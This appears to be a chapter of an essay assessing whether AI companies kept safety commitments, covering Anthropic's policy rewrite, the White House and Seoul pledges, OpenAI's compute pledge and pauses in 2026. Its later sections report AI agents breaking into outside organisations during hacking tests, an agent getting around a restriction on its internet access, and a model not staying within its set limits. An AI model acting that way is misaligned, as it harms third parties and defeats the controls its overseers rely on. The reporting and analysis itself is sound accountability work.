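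Paying the firm £60,000 would leave it where it would have been if it had never counted on the work. Owens and Scanlon think this is the right measure when someone has caused a loss by creating a false expectation. It is too little for a broken promise, because the customers wanted a tested model and still don't have one. Larkfield could come closer to what it promised by paying the testers to finish and agreeing to withdraw the model if they find something serious.

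Compensation doesn't excuse a breach. If it did, a rich company could buy its way out of any promise. Owens similarly argues that a promisor who reserved the right to give a warning or compensation instead of performing wouldn't have handed over the decision to the promisee. If Larkfield released early to beat a competitor and then paid everybody promptly, it still broke its promise, though it behaved much better than a company that broke the same promise and paid nothing. When a company had a strong reason to break its promise, the verdict can depend on how it treated the people who had relied on it. If Larkfield released early to protect the hospitals but told nobody, so that the testers found out from the news, it could excuse the early release but not its failure to tell anyone.

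### Did the company ever mean it?

An insincere promise is as binding as a sincere one. Owens, following Hume, explains that someone who makes a false promise deceives the other person by taking on an obligation he doesn't intend to meet. So if Larkfield published its pledge with no intention of keeping it, it still owed the testers 90 days, and it also lied to them.

A company's arrangements can show what it intended. A company that means to give testers 90 days will put that time in its release schedule, budget for it, and tell the engineers who must hand over the model. If Larkfield's managers had approved a schedule in December with only 30 days of testing, and the company published its 90-day pledge in January, it pledged something it had already decided not to do. It doesn't matter much whether the person who wrote the web page believed the pledge.

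Often the documents will show something less deliberate. The policy team may have written the pledge in good faith, and the managers who set the release dates may never have read it. In that case no one at Larkfield lied, but the company told people they could count on something it had neither decided nor arranged to do. Calling the pledge "never sincere" would be too harsh, since nobody had decided to ignore it. The pledge is still broken when the early release comes, and the carelessness is a reason to doubt the company's other pledges until it shows that somebody is responsible for carrying them out.

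People and companies often abandon promises they meant when they made them, so a later breach doesn't show that a company was lying when it made the commitment. Outsiders seldom see release schedules, so they usually need leaked documents, court records or witnesses to show that it was.

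## Did Anthropic break a promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of the safety framework it had first published in September 2023. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training models, or delay their release, if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 limits that commitment to a few situations that depend on what competitors do. Press reports mostly treated the change as a broken pledge, as in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Most of the crucial wording in this dispute is public, whereas in the dispute about pushing the frontier it was spoken in private.

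### What Anthropic undertook in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level paired dangerous capabilities with the measures the company needed before it trained or deployed a model that had them. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

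The company would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training.

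The central sentence, printed in bold, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. Anthropic evidently expected this to be costly. It pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, it also refused to count competitors' models as part of the background risk when classifying its own. It wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

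Anthropic also wrote that the policy would change. The board had to approve each update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before the change took effect. The company expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level. It described only one case for loosening the rules substantially, an "extreme emergency" in which, for example, a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Even then, it would consult governments first and publish its reasons as far as possible.

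A reader could read this document as a promise to pause when Anthropic's safeguards fell behind, except in an emergency, or as a promise to follow whatever version of the policy Anthropic's board had most recently approved. The company's statement to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, encouraged the first, stronger reading. It described the policy as something "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

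### Nine versions in under three years

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists every version up to July 2026.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced the ASLs and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from safeguards; lengthened the testing interval to six months |
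| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added thresholds for weapons and AI research; dropped the undertaking to define each level's evaluations in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Added that Anthropic may pause in other cases too; redefined the AI research threshold |
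| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; reduced the number of staff who see unredacted risk reports |

With version 2.0, the company also reported on how well it had followed version 1.0. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. These were failures to do what it had committed to, though small ones, and it disclosed them itself. It then relaxed some of the rules it had found hard to follow.

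Version 2 also added a footnote about competitors to clause 7.1.7, which deals with changes to the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it an escape clause. If another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and invest significantly in persuading the United States government to act.

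In 2023, only something like a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe could have justified such a step, but from October 2024 a careless competitor could justify it too. Yet the summary in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would not have known about the exception.

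### The ASL-4 dispute

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The 2023 policy had committed the company to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know what the next danger looked like. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic hadn't done this and had quietly dropped the commitment.

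An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments whenever it liked, saying the board had to approve every change. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. An employee made the same point elsewhere and said the company had tested Opus 4 against those thresholds before releasing it. A critic who had relied on the article then withdrew the accusation and apologised.

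Anthropic was partly right. The 2023 commitment covered ASL-4 capabilities and the tests that would warn of them, but it didn't require the company to specify safeguards in advance. By May 2025 the policy included a threshold called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Obsolete pointed out that the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign evaluations promised in 2023. The employee's other example, the AI R&D-4 threshold for automated AI research, required only ASL-3 security.

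The company had also formally withdrawn the commitment several weeks before the release. In the changelog for version 2.1, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to have each level's evaluations ready before its models reached the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into levels, so it would instead review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned the new commitment but not that it had dropped the old one. "Quietly" fairly describes that summary, though the company hadn't hidden the change.

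When *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared on another forum, a reader noted that Anthropic had applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them, so it may not have reached ASL-3 at all. But the 2023 commitment applied as soon as the ASL-3 tests produced a warning during training. If that happened before 31 March 2025, and the ASL-4 evaluations weren't ready, the company broke its commitment before withdrawing it. If it happened later, the company revised the commitment in time, though few interested people would have seen its reason for doing so.

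### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. To guard against new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. It recommends that the industry go much further and make it unlikely that even a well-funded team of experts could get round the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require RAND SL4, a security standard designed to stop theft by states. Version 2.2 required security of that kind for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, but version 3.0 only recommends it.

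Anthropic also dropped the general commitment to pause and the ladder of future safety levels. It no longer commits to writing an "affirmative case" once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher. An affirmative case is a written argument that Anthropic has reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level.

The company kept its ASL-3 protections. It also kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it has followed its procedures. As before, the board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust.

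Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it will grade itself, though it says these "are not hard commitments". It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some it uses only internally. Anthropic must say in these reports when it thinks a model poses a high risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors in deciding to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

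At first, the policy required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and left out information that an independent researcher would need. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also ask for a review. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

Anthropic still commits itself to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models.

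- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

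Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation people worried about AI tend to fear most. In version 3.1 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is much weaker than promising to pause.

These commitments also depend on what counts as highly capable. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, either Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress would have to be running at double its normal rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up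 research but other factors kept overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic published its reasons for each change, and this threshold may well be hard to define. But in less than five months, it has twice redefined the main trigger for its remaining promises to delay.

### Anthropic's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, led the work on version 3.0. He wasn't at the company when it made the original commitments, and he took significant responsibility for changing them. He had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, as other large projects he had worked on had. He said he would never have agreed that later versions would change only in details.

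He could also point to his earlier writing on "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if its models reach a certain capability. There he had suggested that companies include an escape clause that would apply if someone not following the rules was close to building a more capable model. He said he had expected such policies to work mainly by preparing the way for regulation, and that political support for slowing AI down had turned out far weaker than he had hoped. His critics replied that in the same work he had described companies delaying development if their safeguards weren't ready, and that Anthropic could have made its own commitment conditional from the start if that was what it meant.

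Karnofsky also thought the old rules gave the company bad incentives. If a test result could force it to stop, its staff had a reason to conclude the model was still below the threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. There is no sign that the company fudged that decision, but it is the kind of judgement Karnofsky was worried about.

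Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping on its own would help nobody, and he denied that the new policy was a U-turn. The reasoning in version 3.0 is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research. But Kaplan's claim that stopping would help nobody is too strong. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the company's reasoning, think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted others to act.

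Kaplan's denial of a U-turn is fair about existing safeguards, which Anthropic didn't lower. But the company has reversed its default for future safeguards. Under version 2, it would start with strict measures and might relax them if competitors didn't follow. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker measures and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do, or if it is well ahead of them.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, pointed out that the early texts never defined "commitment", so the company could have used the word for a policy it took seriously but might change. He also admitted that staff, including himself, had made the policy sound firmer than it was. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he also admitted that people could easily get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast" and that the company was responsible for that.

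### The case against Anthropic

The mast is a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to it so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument took place, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. When he pressed them about the frontier dispute, they replied that whatever vague things anyone had said about the frontier, the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold Anthropic to it. Some told him that the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. At most, they conceded that the policy would change as the company learned more.

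In one such exchange, which was public, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. A researcher at the company answered that the critic obviously hadn't read it, and quoted the sentence in bold. After the rewrite, the researcher said he had only meant that the lines were clear, not that the company would never move them. His answer can be read that way, but the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would pause, and he didn't mention that it would do so only if its leaders still thought it should.

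Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable given what the company is trying to do. But he thinks Anthropic should never have published it as a commitment, and should be held accountable for having done so. He suggested that the company could have described the policy as an internal document, released for transparency and subject to change at any time.

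Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, came to much the same view. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly and in advance, which he thought showed more integrity than keeping the old wording and ignoring it later, but he still thought the company had broken important promises. He argued that a company can be right to break a promise and still have to face consequences for breaking it, and for making one it was never likely to keep. He also disagreed that the new policy merely extended the footnote on competitors, because Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold.

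Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, said Anthropic had benefited from the pledge by using it in recruiting, in answering critics and in policy debates. If he is right, the strong reading was useful to Anthropic for as long as people believed it. Outsiders did understand the pledge that way. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, one of the institute's directors, took the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building its systems if it could no longer keep them safe.

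### Who relied on it?

Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in the claim that people had relied on the pledge, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. He couldn't remember coming across such a case.

The answers he got were specific about what Anthropic's staff had said, but vaguer about what people had done as a result. Habryka described his own conversations. Another person said employees had told them in 2022 that the company wouldn't push the frontier, and later that the policy would keep it safe. In both cases the employees were defending their decision to work there. One critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge, but didn't name any.

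Habryka also described reliance on a much larger scale. Around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between campaigning for immediate limits on training and working on tests and conditional commitments. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money went into the second approach. Others thought he was exaggerating, since many researchers had kept working on technical problems. But someone who had once disagreed with him about such policies said his view had held up better than their own.

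This is good evidence that many people expected Anthropic to keep the pledge, but weak evidence that any particular person lost something by relying on it. How much that matters depends on which theory of promising is right. Thomson would ask who was worse off, while for Scanlon it is enough that Anthropic deliberately encouraged an expectation and then disappointed it.

### Applying the test

Both sides agree on most of the facts needed for the previous section's test. The board approved the policy, so Anthropic spoke with full authority, and it plainly invited people to rely on what it said. None of the people it made the commitment to released Anthropic from it. Anthropic consulted the Trust, which oversees the company, but that is not the same as getting those people's agreement.

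The condition in the footnote hadn't been met either. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful competitors kept going, "has not yet arisen". So the commitment hadn't lapsed, and the company had to rely on its power to amend the policy.

The two sides dispute how far the board's power to change the policy went. The 2023 procedure didn't limit what the board could change, and Anthropic followed it. On that basis, Anthropic revised its commitment as the terms allowed, and it had already warned careful readers in an October 2024 footnote that competition might lead it to lower its safeguards. But the company had also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and had described a substantial loosening only as a response to an extreme emergency. Such strict conditions would have had little point if the board could drop the pause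 in ordinary circumstances.

The documents alone slightly favor Anthropic, because "we expect most updates to be incremental" is a prediction, not a limit. But the company should be judged by the promise its staff described. Although an employee's casual remark doesn't normally bind a company, many employees said the same thing over several years, in public and in private, and it matched what Anthropic had told the British government. Anthropic didn't correct the impression, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for it.

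Anthropic had a more respectable excuse for abandoning that promise than wanting to make money. If Kaplan is right that a lone pause would leave the world less safe, keeping the promise might have harmed the people it was meant to protect. But Anthropic already knew about competition when it made the promise. It wrote about the danger of a "race to the bottom" in the 2023 policy, and critics warned at the time that competitive pressure would weaken the commitment. Another researcher at the company said it had misjudged how much progress there would be on policy and coordination by 2026, but Anthropic took that risk when it made the commitment without conditions.

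Anthropic could also have waited. No pause was due in February 2026, and if a reckless competitor had later pulled ahead, it could have used the footnote and explained why. Williams and Freund reply that a company in that position would be tempted to argue that it was adding very little to the risk, whether or not this was true. They think it is better to admit now that the company wouldn't keep the promise. That is a strong argument for changing the policy, but it doesn't excuse having told people that the policy would hold.

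Anthropic therefore broke a promise to some people but not to others. It broke one to anyone who gave up campaigning for a pause in 2023 because its staff assured them that the company could not back out of its commitments. But people who knew the policy only from the 2024 or 2025 text, and had read the footnote, saw Anthropic revise a commitment that it had said it might revise.

### What early notice excuses

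Anthropic changed the policy before any pause was due, so it avoided the worst way of breaking such a promise, which would have been to train a dangerous model first and rewrite the policy afterwards. It also explained the change publicly and at length. It therefore largely meets the everyday standard that the reader proposed in November 2025. Other companies, legislators and Anthropic's own staff can now plan for the possibility that it will not pause.

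The notice was early only in the sense that it came before any pause was required. Version 3.0 took effect on the day that Anthropic (2026) announced it, so nobody outside the company who had relied on the old policy had a chance to object while it was still in force. Saying in advance that you won't keep a promise still breaks it, and some people may already have made decisions based on it. For example, an engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pledge can't get back the years she spent helping to build its models, even if she resigns.

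## How well have AI companies kept their other safety commitments?

The dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns one company's document, which critics picked out because something had gone wrong. Promises that many companies made together, in the same words, are a fairer sample. Companies have made two large sets of these, one to the White House in 2023 and one to the British and South Korean governments in 2024.

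### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

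In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. The White House had not said what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

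The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Scores were weakest on protecting model weights. The paper lists the average for this area as both 17% and 23%, because Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the table. At least ten of the companies had published nothing on the subject that earned a point.

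The 53% figure measures what companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required disclosure. A company might guard its model weights very well and have good reasons not to describe how.

The scores can also be too generous. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but many of them earned those points because they made no models that generate sound or images. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway. These points are weak evidence of whether a company will keep a promise when it would prefer not to.

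Some of the commitments were also very hard to break. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the companies meant to follow it only until regulation on the same issues took effect. Wang and colleagues doubted that phrases as broad as "protecting children" were meaningful commitments.

In March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website. It appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them. Deleting a promise from a web page doesn't break or end it, so if Clark was right, the only change was that readers could no longer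 find the text. But he explained this only after a watchdog group had noticed the deletion, and people who had relied on the commitments shouldn't have had to learn of it that way.

### The promises made in Seoul

The second set is easier to check because it had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and the UK government announced that they would do so before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In its framework, each company would set out the thresholds at which it considered risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

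By about the deadline, ten of the 16 had each published a document that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists as a framework in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The one from Elon Musk's company xAI was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing.

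The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was stricter. It found that ten of the 16 had failed to meet every part of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had published documents. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, only one more than the earlier list. The remaining eight signatories included all three Chinese companies that had signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

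The most recent independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The companies' overall grades look different when compared with what each company had promised in Seoul.

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Published a framework? | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
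| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu AI | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

Mistral and Z.ai broke their promise to two governments to publish a framework. Sixteen months after the deadline, neither had published one. It is hard to see what could excuse them, since writing a policy takes an AI company very little effort. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to adapt (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but it doesn't explain the missing framework, because Meta had also released open models and still published one.

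Alibaba and DeepSeek also have no framework, but they never promised one, so they may be as careless as Mistral, or more so, without having broken their word. xAI does have a framework, but the reviewers found nothing in it that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The Seoul text asked for that connection, so xAI kept the easily checked part of its promise by publishing a framework but missed the more important part.

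The grades also depend on who awards them. As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. These are reasons to be careful with small differences in grade, such as between a C and a D+, but not to doubt factual findings, such as whether Mistral published a document.

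### Frameworks that are hard to break

Even the published frameworks may not bind the companies to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 of them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field, but a company that adopted all the best practices already in use at its competitors would have scored 54%. The frameworks were often worded so vaguely that outsiders couldn't determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

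Meta's framework promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". If Meta decides what is commercially practicable, this comes close to what contract law calls an illusory promise. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The Seoul text made no exception for what competitors do.

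The Future of Life Institute says that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Each company could amend its own framework, but doing so doesn't release it from the commitments it made to two governments in 2024. Neither government appears to have released any of the companies from them.

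Still, the Seoul promise let each company set its own thresholds and judge whether its models stayed below them. A company breaks the promise if it develops or deploys a model that it believes exceeds its thresholds, or if it is dishonest in judging whether a model does. The reviewers mainly object to what companies now say they would do if a model exceeded the thresholds, which is closer to announcing a breach in advance than to committing one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This is harsher than the frameworks, which mostly reserve a right to proceed and don't announce a plan to.

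### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to give its new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years. The team was led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Because the pledge included a specific figure, it is a better test than most of whether AI companies keep their safety commitments.

The company published the pledge on its website under the names of the people who would run the team, so they had authority to make it. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, so it encouraged potential recruits to rely on the pledge. The pledge was not conditional on customer demand or competition from other companies.

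In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for specialised AI chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

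OpenAI could argue that it hadn't broken the pledge. If the computing power it had secured by July 2023 equals 100 units, it had to give the effort 20 units by July 2027. Spread evenly, that is five units a year, or a little over four by the time the team closed. But OpenAI didn't promise in the announcement to spread the computing power evenly, so a slow start wasn't a breach in itself. OpenAI could also say that it had made the pledge to a field of research, and that other teams took over the work.

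These arguments would be stronger if OpenAI had published its figures when it closed the team. The pledge also became easier to keep over time, because it covered 20% of a fixed stock of computing power while the company's total kept growing. If the total grew tenfold, the pledge would be 2% of it. Heavy demand for chips can't excuse the shortfall, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT seven months before the pledge and knew how fast demand was rising.

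If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke this promise. The sources were anonymous, so some doubt remains, but Leike's own statement supports them. It is less clear whether OpenAI ever meant to keep the promise. Leaders who intended to hand over a fifth of their computing power would normally have decided how to calculate that share and budgeted for it. If nobody did, the pledge was careless from the start, even if the people who announced it were sincere.

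### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the model card that normally describes a model's testing and limits. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days later, and a longer report later that month.

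In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

The reply partly missed the complaint. The legislators objected to late publication, and a company can test a model thoroughly and still tell the public nothing. Their case also had a weakness. In Seoul the companies agreed to be open about how they carried out their commitments, and in 2023 they had told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, but neither text required the reports to come out on the day of release.

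What people could reasonably have expected from Google's promise therefore matters more than the dates alone. A safety report is meant to let outsiders judge a model's risks while there is still time to act on them. For three weeks the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro but couldn't read about its risks, and calling the release experimental didn't change that. Google probably kept the letter of its promise, though late, but it fell short of what people could reasonably have expected. The failure was much smaller than OpenAI's, and Google fixed it within weeks, but the promise was one of the easiest on the list to keep, since Google had presumably done the tests already and only had to write them up.

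### Outside evaluators inside the companies

One newer pledge is too recent to judge. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever other companies did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

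Both men were speaking about the conduct of companies they run, so outsiders could reasonably assume they had the authority to promise this. As of 7 October 2026, there seemed to be no public account of an evaluator working under either pledge, but less than four weeks had passed, so it would be unfair to call that a breach.

The pledge also doesn't specify how much access or independence the evaluators will have. An evaluator might see every training run and be free to publish, or might work in the company's office but get only a monthly briefing under a confidentiality agreement. Either company could call both arrangements embedded evaluation. Anyone who wants to judge the pledge a year from now will need to know who chose the evaluators, what they could see, whether the company could dismiss them, and whether they could publish findings it disliked. The pledge will be worth much more if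 the companies settle these points before the first unfavorable finding.

OpenAI had recently shown that it could let outsiders investigate an incident. In August 2026 METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published reports on an attack that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out in July. But the attack had already become public when they investigated it, whereas an embedded evaluator is supposed to notice problems that the company hasn't announced.

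### The pauses of 2026

People who defend the companies can point to several occasions in 2026 when they held back at real cost. Most of these followed incidents.

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. According to its own account in *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, the Press Trust of India reported, said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

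Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in a post on 31 August. The two promises to delay that remained in its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require these steps, since both depend on competitors' progress.

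These decisions show that both companies will sometimes accept a delay for safety, which some of their critics had doubted. They are weaker evidence that the companies keep their promises, because a company can respond sensibly to a danger and still break its commitments.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. This seems to have been a decision about one model rather than the keeping of an earlier promise. It was probably expensive and may well have been right. But leaders who hold back one model because they think it unsafe could release the next because they think it safe enough, whereas a promise is supposed to constrain them when they would rather go ahead.

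One decision comes close to keeping an earlier promise. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches its highest danger level, called Critical. On 7 August 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, had reached that level in hacking. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI therefore acted on its rule before it was certain that the rule applied, and gave up some progress to do so. However, it's unclear how much the framework influenced the decision, because the attack on Hugging Face less than a month earlier would have given OpenAI strong reasons to tighten its controls anyway.

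OpenAI said of its September pause that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI itself will judge whether it has met this new commitment, so the useful evidence will be whether it says what the safeguards are.

### Do companies always renege when the bill comes due?

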